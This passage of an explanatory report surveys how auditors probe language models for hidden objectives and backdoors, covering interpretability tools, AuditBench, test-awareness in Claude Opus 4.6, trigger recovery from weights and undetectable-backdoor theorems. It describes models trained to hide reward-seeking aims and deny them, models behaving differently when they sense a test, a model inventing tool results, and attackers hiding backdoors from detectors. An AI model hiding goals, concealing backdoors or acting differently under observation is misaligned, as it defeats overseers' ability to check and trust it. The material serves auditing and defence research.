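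The comparison requires the published weights, so a customer of a closed model has no independent copy to test against. If the translation office's supplier hosts an open-weight model, the office can ask a laboratory to run the comparison every few months. If the office runs the model itself, it can check the file's hash and control the prompt, the filters and the compression.

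## What audits of a model's internals have found

Even with the right file and settings, a laboratory cannot read weights the way a programmer reads code. In a hand-written translation program, a programmer could find the line that handles dates and correct it. A language model has no such line. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training spreads the handling of dates over a great many weights, which also help with names, grammar and other tasks.

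Activations are more useful to inspect than weights because they are specific to one input. But a single activation rarely represents a single idea either, so researchers have built tools that translate whole sets of activations into words.

### Four ways to read activations

Researchers often try these tools on a model whose secret they already know. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned twenty copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. Each copy had its own secret word, such as "smile". The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

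The logit lens is the oldest of the four tools. A language model normally turns activations into words only after its last layer. It multiplies them by a table of weights with one row for each token, which gives every token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step to the activations of a middle layer instead. While the "smile" model was writing hints, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. To guess the word, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, excluded the tokens the model had written, and chose the remaining token with the highest average.

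A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum, which, leaving out a constant, is h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Here h is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder is trained to match h closely while keeping nearly every f at zero. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name. Cywiński and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and the one for "smile" was strongly active at many points in the hints.

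With one guess per attempt, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder each found the secret word at least once in ten attempts for 35% of the models. With five guesses, the logit lens reached 75% and the autoencoder 55%. Asking the models for the word never worked. The best method used a second language model that read only the hints, and it found the word for 95% of the models without access to their internals. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that is hiding an objective, because such a model would not supply hints on request.

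An activation oracle lets an auditor ask questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt. They trained it on about a million questions with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activations. To question a Taboo model, they copied its activations into the oracle's prompt and asked for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. These figures are for single answers to a different set of prompts, so they are not comparable with the 35% above.

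*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which the auditor could have read directly. The Taboo test at least rules out copying the answer from the text, because the secret word never appears there.

An auditor may also not know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without any question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs at the AI company Anthropic from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both first practise on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude, because an untrained verbaliser produces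 nonsense. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ, without access to h.
3. The training software calculates the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² for each description.
4. It adjusts the verbaliser to make the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to shrink the errors.

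The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, on a scale where 0 means always returning the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. These steps don't require a description to be true or even readable, but the practice summaries and a penalty for straying too far from ordinary text keep the descriptions in recognisable English.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on Taboo models built from a different base, Qwen3-8B. Claude read each NLA description and made three guesses at the secret word. For six of the words, including "smile", the NLA revealed the word more reliably when it read an earlier layer than when it read layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once recovered those six words more often. An auditor who picks the wrong layer can therefore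 miss a secret that the tool can find.

### Finding a planted behaviour

A secret noun is convenient to test with, but auditors worry more about hidden behaviours, which are tendencies that questioning the model does not reveal and ordinary tests may miss. To find out whether auditors can detect such a behaviour, researchers deliberately build one into a model without telling the auditors what it is.

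Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an audit by human auditors. One group trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The group invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude about them through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then also exploited quirks it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had a general aim of scoring highly. Further training stopped it from admitting this aim.

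Four teams with differing access to the model and its training data investigated it, and three found its objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the data. On the fastest team, a single researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the sparse-autoencoder features that became active, and found one that responded most strongly to training documents about the model's quirks. The team worked out the rest from those documents.

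Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same sentence turned up such documents just as well. The sparse autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from an example of the model's odd behavior. Searching the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote that recipe included some about reward-model quirks. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

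Four teams are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to investigate. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, by teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then applying either milder or stronger training against confessing. The milder training used example replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger training also penalised confessions. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

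With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool, which does not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many varied openings, and the model under audit continues each one as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Results for white-box tools, which do use the internals, depended on how the behaviour had got into the model. These tools included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles.

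| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of adding a white-box tool to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost no change |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a model variant that tries to please reward models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other tools for reading internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put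 chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

Two details of this test favoured the NLA. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited whatever that model had learned from the made-up documents. Only an auditor who has the weights can make such a copy. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier scheme had undervalued.

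### Why the results differ

The NLA's failure rate of at least 85% is not directly comparable with the 35.5% success rate that AuditBench's agent achieved by chatting, because the two tests set different tasks. An AuditBench agent has to name a behaviour, and some of the behaviours are plain in ordinary replies, such as flattery from a model trained to flatter everyone. In the NLA test, the agent had to find the unstated reason that connected dozens of habits, not just notice one of them, such as the chocolate in the recipes. Chatting rarely reveals that reason. The baseline in the NLA test was under 3%, and AuditBench did not test NLAs.

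Access to training data matters as much. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the early training data, which contained the made-up documents, the agents found them almost immediately and the NLA didn't help. Three of Anthropic's human teams had also succeeded by using the training data. An NLA helped most when that data was unavailable, as it is for an outsider who downloads a model without its training records.

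Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the auditing agent fails to use it. One of their models cheats at programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another white-box tool steers the model towards honesty, but steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

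The same kind of evidence made a large difference with another behaviour. Chat alone exposed a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and an activation oracle to 14, although the best black-box tools reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so AuditBench probably understates what an auditor could now get from the same evidence.

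### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Nobody had planted a behaviour in this model, so the auditors had no known answer to check their findings against.

Researchers examined whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests. If it did, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence of how it behaves with real users. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions of the model's internals included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

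Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then took 50 random tokens from each reply in a range of tests, and counted the reply as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of them clearly referred to being tested. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware in 16% of runs of a coding test that tempts it to destroy files, though it never mentioned being tested in that test. It was test-aware in 26% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and in under 1% of conversations with real users.

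Nobody can directly observe what the model represented, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, and it rose when they steered the activations towards the idea of being tested. This makes the measure useful for comparing one test with another, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In the blackmail test, for instance, Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test in more replies than the NLA flagged.

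An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. One of these messages mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

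The NLA may not have been necessary for that discovery. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the fault and asked for likely causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the right cause in its first three guesses in all ten tries, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. With or without the NLA, someone still had to check the training data to confirm the cause, and only Anthropic could do that.

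Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Claude, because its weights are secret. They can do similar work on open-weight models, since Anthropic has released its code and several trained NLAs. Training one for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Running an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes up to 500 tokens about every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

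### Invented details and misplaced evidence

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. An NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. An auditor can catch this kind of error by reading the passage, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training target. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. For example, two clerks might always call a particular tax notice "the one about the dog" and find it every time, even though the notice doesn't mention a dog.

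Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that individual claims are unreliable. They read the descriptions for themes, which are right more often than names and quotations, and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They also tested whether a description matches something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but editing a description unrelated to the model's plan should not have worked at all.

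Better training may reduce the number of invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. By changing the training signal, they limited this increase in three families of open models, including Apertus, while keeping the gain in usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved accuracy by adding a short final round of training in which Claude rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they had tried this throughout training, the NLA produced fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Both teams tested their methods against the text the model was reading, so the results offer less assurance about descriptions of its reasoning.

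Accurate evidence can also be irrelevant to the case. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For one set of reports, the model received readings of another model's internals that belonged to a different passage, with no warning of the mismatch. Human reviewers found that 39 of these 60 reports were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the internal evidence. They were correct because the model had also been given the passage itself. Only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

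The reports cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.7 items per report compared with 10.1. A larger auditor might detect the mismatch, and internals matter less in a task where the answer is in the text. But a translation office could use Yoo's method. If a laboratory reports that a model's activations support its conclusion, the office can ask it to repeat the analysis with activations from an unrelated letter. If the conclusion is the same, the original activations did not support it.

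### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. In a Taboo model, an auditor can look for the secret word, such as "smile", by searching for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. An ordinary mistake is usually caused by something in the prompt, which may be harder to distinguish from the rest of the prompt.

In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on mistakes and oddities that had arisen naturally. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was given a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and said in 26 of 30 replies that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9. The code gives 2 to 11. When an AI investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the misleading names were the cause.

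The researchers collected about 1,300 such edits for Gemma, half of which changed the behaviour. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of each edit from the transcript, with or without one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding a tool changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The result was the same with a second audited model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

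The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing report a more encouraging result with a natural fault. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. An auditor could not tell from the reply that the result was invented, but the NLA's descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". Similar warnings appeared for only about 1% of honest transcripts, although the detection rate varied a lot between training runs.

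Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the effect of an edit when they can make the edit and look. If the translation model drops a deadline, the office can reword the letter and run it again. It is much harder to design an edit that shows whether a model behaved well only because it classified the situation as a test, and Anthropic examines internals to answer questions of that kind. Karvonen and colleagues count their result as evidence against relying on the tools for those questions too, since the tools did not help even where the answers could be checked.

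## Hidden triggers and the limits of inspecting weights

Rewording a letter and running the model again only helps if the tester thinks of the right words. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. For example, a translation model might handle every tax notice correctly unless the notice mentions "the Alder survey", and then change the bank account number for payments. The 1,000 letters that the bilingual lawyers checked would almost certainly not contain that phrase. Their finding that serious errors affect fewer than 0.3% of letters could be true even if anyone who knew the phrase could produce a false account number at will.

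Guessing the trigger phrase is not feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token ones. By contrast, the auditing agent in AuditBench could find some hidden behaviours by chance while chatting with a model.

### The case for looking in the weights

Whatever makes the model react to the phrase must already be in the weights, even when the input doesn't contain the phrase. An inspector might therefore find the backdoor's effect without knowing its trigger and without running the model, which may be dangerous.

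The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a trigger can be found because it is in the file. Fine-tuning can shift billions of weights slightly, and most of those shifts serve the ordinary task. In November 2026 two researchers separately tested whether the few shifts behind a trigger stand out from the rest.

### Reading a summary of the change

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a team that trusts one model and receives a fine-tuned version of it from a supplier. The team knows what the fine-tuning was for and wants to know whether it did anything else. In the main example, a hidden trigger makes the model write code that contacts a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

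A script compares the old and new weights and works out which tokens the change affects most. It prints them on one page, along with how many clean fine-tuned models show the same effect. On one such page, the change pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test", an effect seen in none of 22 clean models. GPT-6 Astra read the page and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose, then estimated the probability that the new model did something relevant to security that the description did not cover. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

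GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, and when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. Its verdicts therefore depended on the right evidence, unlike many of the audit reports in Yoo's experiment. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 but wrongly flagged 26 clean models, so the information on the page probably accounts for most of the detections.

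These results cover a narrow case. The main tests used Gemma 3 270M, which has about 270 million weights. In a small trial with a one-billion-weight version, all 9 backdoored models were flagged and none of the 27 clean ones were, but Bulut had designed the page around this kind of backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged only 6 of 15 models that sent an extra web request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. It flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful behaviours that another AI system had proposed.

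The method also failed on adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. Suppliers often deliver an adapter instead of a whole new model. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters. One of the two tables on the page was empty because it describes a part of the model that these adapters don't change.

A test that ran the models did better and took little compute. Bulut gave the old and new models six ordinary tasks, none containing the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the new model assigned much higher probabilities than the old one did. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also wrongly flagged 1 of 160 clean models and 1 of 48 clean adapters. Chance could explain the gap between 46 and 40 but not the gap on adapters.

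This test works because training the backdoor into the model also made "invalid" more likely without the trigger. The increase was usually too small to change the code the model wrote, but large enough to show in its probabilities. A tester who sees only finished text would miss it, while one who downloads the weights can get those probabilities. The result therefore supports publishing weights, even though Bulut learned more from running the model than from reading the weights.

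### Recovering the trigger

Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but never what sets it off. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover the trigger itself. One of Khilar's models answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. To find the trigger, Khilar uses the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it:

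1. Subtract the weights of a trusted clean version from the suspect's weights. Call the difference ΔW.
2. For each token, take the list of numbers x that represents it inside the original model, and calculate σ = ‖ΔWx‖, which measures how strongly the change acts on that token.
3. Make the same comparison between pairs of clean versions, to find the token's usual score μ and how much that score varies, s.
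4. Calculate z = (σ − μ)/s, and report the word-like token with the highest z in any of the early layers examined.

Steps 3 and 4 are essential because fine-tuning the same original model tends to affect the same tokens, whatever the training is for. Suppose "the" scores 20 and "ledger" scores 9. If "the" usually scores 19 and varies by 2, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" usually scores 3 and varies by 1, its z is 6, so it ranks above "the" despite its lower raw score. The method did report "ledger" for the "Quartz ledger:" model.

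In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are about a twentieth the size of the Olmo model that Nextcloud uses. The 14 cases used only six different phrases and a single quiz task. Khilar did not test the finished method on any model with more than half a billion weights.

When the method finds a possible trigger, someone still has to run the model to check it. When Khilar restored every weight that the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. In another model, the method still found the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

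Khilar also tested attackers who know the method. The most effective kind reduced recovery to 0 of 2 in every variant, while the backdoor kept working perfectly. Bulut did not test this kind of attacker, although a dishonest supplier could gain the same knowledge by reading the two papers.

### Larger models

Older evidence suggests that reading weights gets harder as models grow. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters that scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, reached a similar conclusion after a programme that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that weight analysis works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison. In large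 models the signs become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor worked better, but took much more computation.

Strong detection results did not always hold on other models. In one round with language models, the four best detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. Reese and colleagues then tested them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst result was close to guessing.

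Running the model helps find backdoors in somewhat larger models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in twenty (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05).

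Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods for finding hidden behaviour in a model with four billion weights. The best method for reading weights ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would not. They also found that an attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that read weights, or from methods that compare outputs and activations, and no single method withstood both attacks.

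Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers ranked the phrase just as highly in these controls. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize, which is not yet evidence that the phrase does any harm.

### What a flag is worth

An office that receives a flag needs to know how likely the model is to have a backdoor. That depends on how common backdoors are as well as on the test's accuracy. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the test catches and f its false positive rate, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). The table applies Bulut's figures, d = 85% and f = 2.2%, to 10,000 models.

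| Models with a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85 | about 218 | about 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 or 9 | about 220 | about 4% |

Most flags would be false alarms in both cases because clean models far outnumber those with hidden triggers. The actual false positive rate could also be higher than 2.2%. At Bulut's upper limit of 4.07%, the share of correct flags would fall from 28% to about 17%.

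Repeating the review would not fix most of these errors. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of the seven misjudged clean models again when Bulut changed the description of their purpose. The office would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, for instance by testing the change the reviewer described. The office may also find a real fault that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which attackers can exploit and detectors can mistake for backdoors.

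### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools would improve these numbers, but there may be a limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could keep a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

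Their main theorem is that, for certain training methods, a dishonest company can produce a backdoored model that no efficient algorithm can tell from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing, even if the bank checking it has all the weights and training data. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes methods too slow to use.

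The proof shows that an efficient detector would solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For one of the two training methods covered, that problem belongs to a family that cryptographers use for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on this belief, and such beliefs occasionally turn out to be wrong, as the attack on SIDH showed.

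The theorem does not directly cover language models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, in which training adjusts only the output layer, whereas developers of language models train many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also prove a weaker result for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In that result, an auditor who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. An auditor with the weights might detect the tampering but still could not feasibly find such an input.

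Later work has brought the theory closer to modern systems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of networks with many layers. Its backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which is different from a trigger phrase. Khilar mentions another extension, to image models that include transformers, the type of network behind most language models. None of these results proves that a large language model trained in the usual way can hide a trigger phrase from everyone who has its weights.

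There is also a theorem in the inspector's favour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret reaches the model only through the answers attached to doctored training examples. The argument is short:

1. If training on such examples gives the model a working trigger rule, then training is a way to learn that rule from examples.
2. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
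3. So any rule that an attacker can plant this way, a defender can reconstruct.

Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights showed the same pattern. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attackers' models applied it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. Both accuracies stayed near 50% when the rule was too hard to learn.

This helps the translation office less than it may seem to, because the defender needs many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and the office has none that do. Kaneko also proves only that a defender can reconstruct a rule from such examples, not that a defender can detect a backdoor in the first place. A supplier who controls the whole training process can do more than doctor training examples, so the theorem protects better against contaminated data than against a dishonest supplier.

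### What a clean result is worth

The formula for flags also works for models that pass. The review misses 15 of every 100 models with the kind of backdoor Bulut's page was designed for, and it clears nearly all the clean ones. If 1 model in 100 has such a backdoor, the chance that a particular model has one falls from 1% before the review to about 0.15% once it passes. An office could reasonably count that in the model's favour.

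By the same calculation, passing the review doesn't make an adapter any less likely to have a backdoor. The chance stays at 1%, because the review flagged none of the 48 backdoored adapters and none of the 48 clean ones. The same is true for a backdoor that changes one character. A clean inspection lowers suspicion only of faults that the inspection has been shown to catch in similar models, and it never proves that a model has no backdoor.

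AI auditors can be reluctant to declare a model clean. Bulut describes a separate experiment in which GPT-6 Astra could inspect the models' weights and run them. Of 103 public models that the experimenters had not altered, it flagged one and declined to give a verdict on the other 102.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a model trained by an untrusted party has to assume it may contain a backdoor, and they call for defences that do not rely on finding it. One suggestion is to make the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, including how it chose its random numbers. The translation office can guard against the false account number more simply, by comparing the number in every finished letter with its own records. This would catch the change whatever phrase triggered it.

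## Training-data records and what they have exposed

If a supplier trained a model to swap account numbers, the training data contained examples of the swap. An office that could search those data could find the examples without guessing the phrase "the Alder survey". It could pull out every training example that contains an account number and check that the number in the translation matches the original. Access to the training data also helped Anthropic's auditing teams find a hidden objective. But a dishonest supplier would leave the doctored examples out of the published record, so the search works only if the record is complete.

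### What a record contains

A full provenance record has six parts. For one batch of the translation model's data, they might look like this:

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the developer got the data | A government archive of court letters |
| Licence | The terms on which the owner lets others use them | Free for research but not for commercial products |
| Consent | Whether the people in the data agreed to this use | Nobody asked the people who received the letters |
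| Collection date | When the developer copied the data | March 2024, before a change in tax law |
| Filtering | What the developer removed or altered | Names, and letters under 50 words |
| Link to a model | Which model trained on the data, and at what stage | Version 2 only, during fine-tuning |

Licence and consent are easy to confuse, but the archive may have the right to license the letters even though no recipient agreed to their use. The link to a model is easy to forget. Without it, the office has a description of some letters but cannot tell whether its model was trained on them.

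Developers publish information about training data in three forms. A summary describes the data in words and rough numbers. A searchable corpus lets outsiders search the data for particular text. A tracing tool finds training text that resembles a given piece of the model's output.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the form of training-data disclosure people need depends on what they want to know. An accurate summary is enough for a customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data. A person who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on their letters needs to be able to search the data for them, and Shen and colleagues found no current law that requires developers to allow this. An auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent all of a region's languages fairly.

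### Tracing an answer to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tracing tool that Ai2 built for its Olmo models. It compares a reply with everything the model trained on, which for the largest model they covered was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only stretches that are not part of a longer match. No stretch may run past the end of a sentence.
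2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, up to a number equal to 5% of the tokens in the reply.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the reply, giving more weight to rare words.

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for each reply would take far too long, so Ai2 sorts the data in advance. The result is like a dictionary with one entry for every position in the training text, where each entry is the text from that position onwards and the entries are sorted alphabetically. To find the longest match for the part of a reply that begins "within thirty days of receiving this notice", the software finds where those words would fall in the dictionary. The entry that shares the longest opening with them is either just before or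 just after that place, so the software compares only those two. Each step of the search halves the remaining entries, so about 42 steps are enough (2^42 ≈ 4.4 trillion).

In step 2, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products. Three common tokens that each make up 1% of the training data give 0.01³, or one in a million. Two rarer tokens, with frequencies of one in ten thousand and one in a million, give one in ten billion, so the shorter phrase is more distinctive. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average length in Ai2's speed test, the tool keeps 23 stretches. The search took about 4.5 seconds.

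In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlighted the words and showed web pages that contained them, usually with a link to the original. A user can then judge whether the pages are reliable. The documents are not always on topic. When a human expert rated an earlier version of the tool from 0 to 3 for relevance, the first document shown averaged 1.90 and the first five averaged 1.43.

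### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents should not be read as causes of the reply, or as evidence that it is correct. The effect of a document x on a reply is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of x = P(reply, after training on all the data) − P(reply, after training on all the data except x)

Suppose 200 training documents state that an appeal must arrive within thirty days. The tool shows ten of them. If any one of the 200 were removed, the model would almost certainly still write "thirty days", so each document's effect is close to zero. The model might also have learned the rule from a paraphrase or from a text in another language, which the tool cannot match.

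Models can produce a passage that was never in their training data. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models completed texts word for word by joining smaller fragments, although the training data contained none of the word sequences that the experimenters searched for. Failing to find a work in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model did not learn from some altered form of it.

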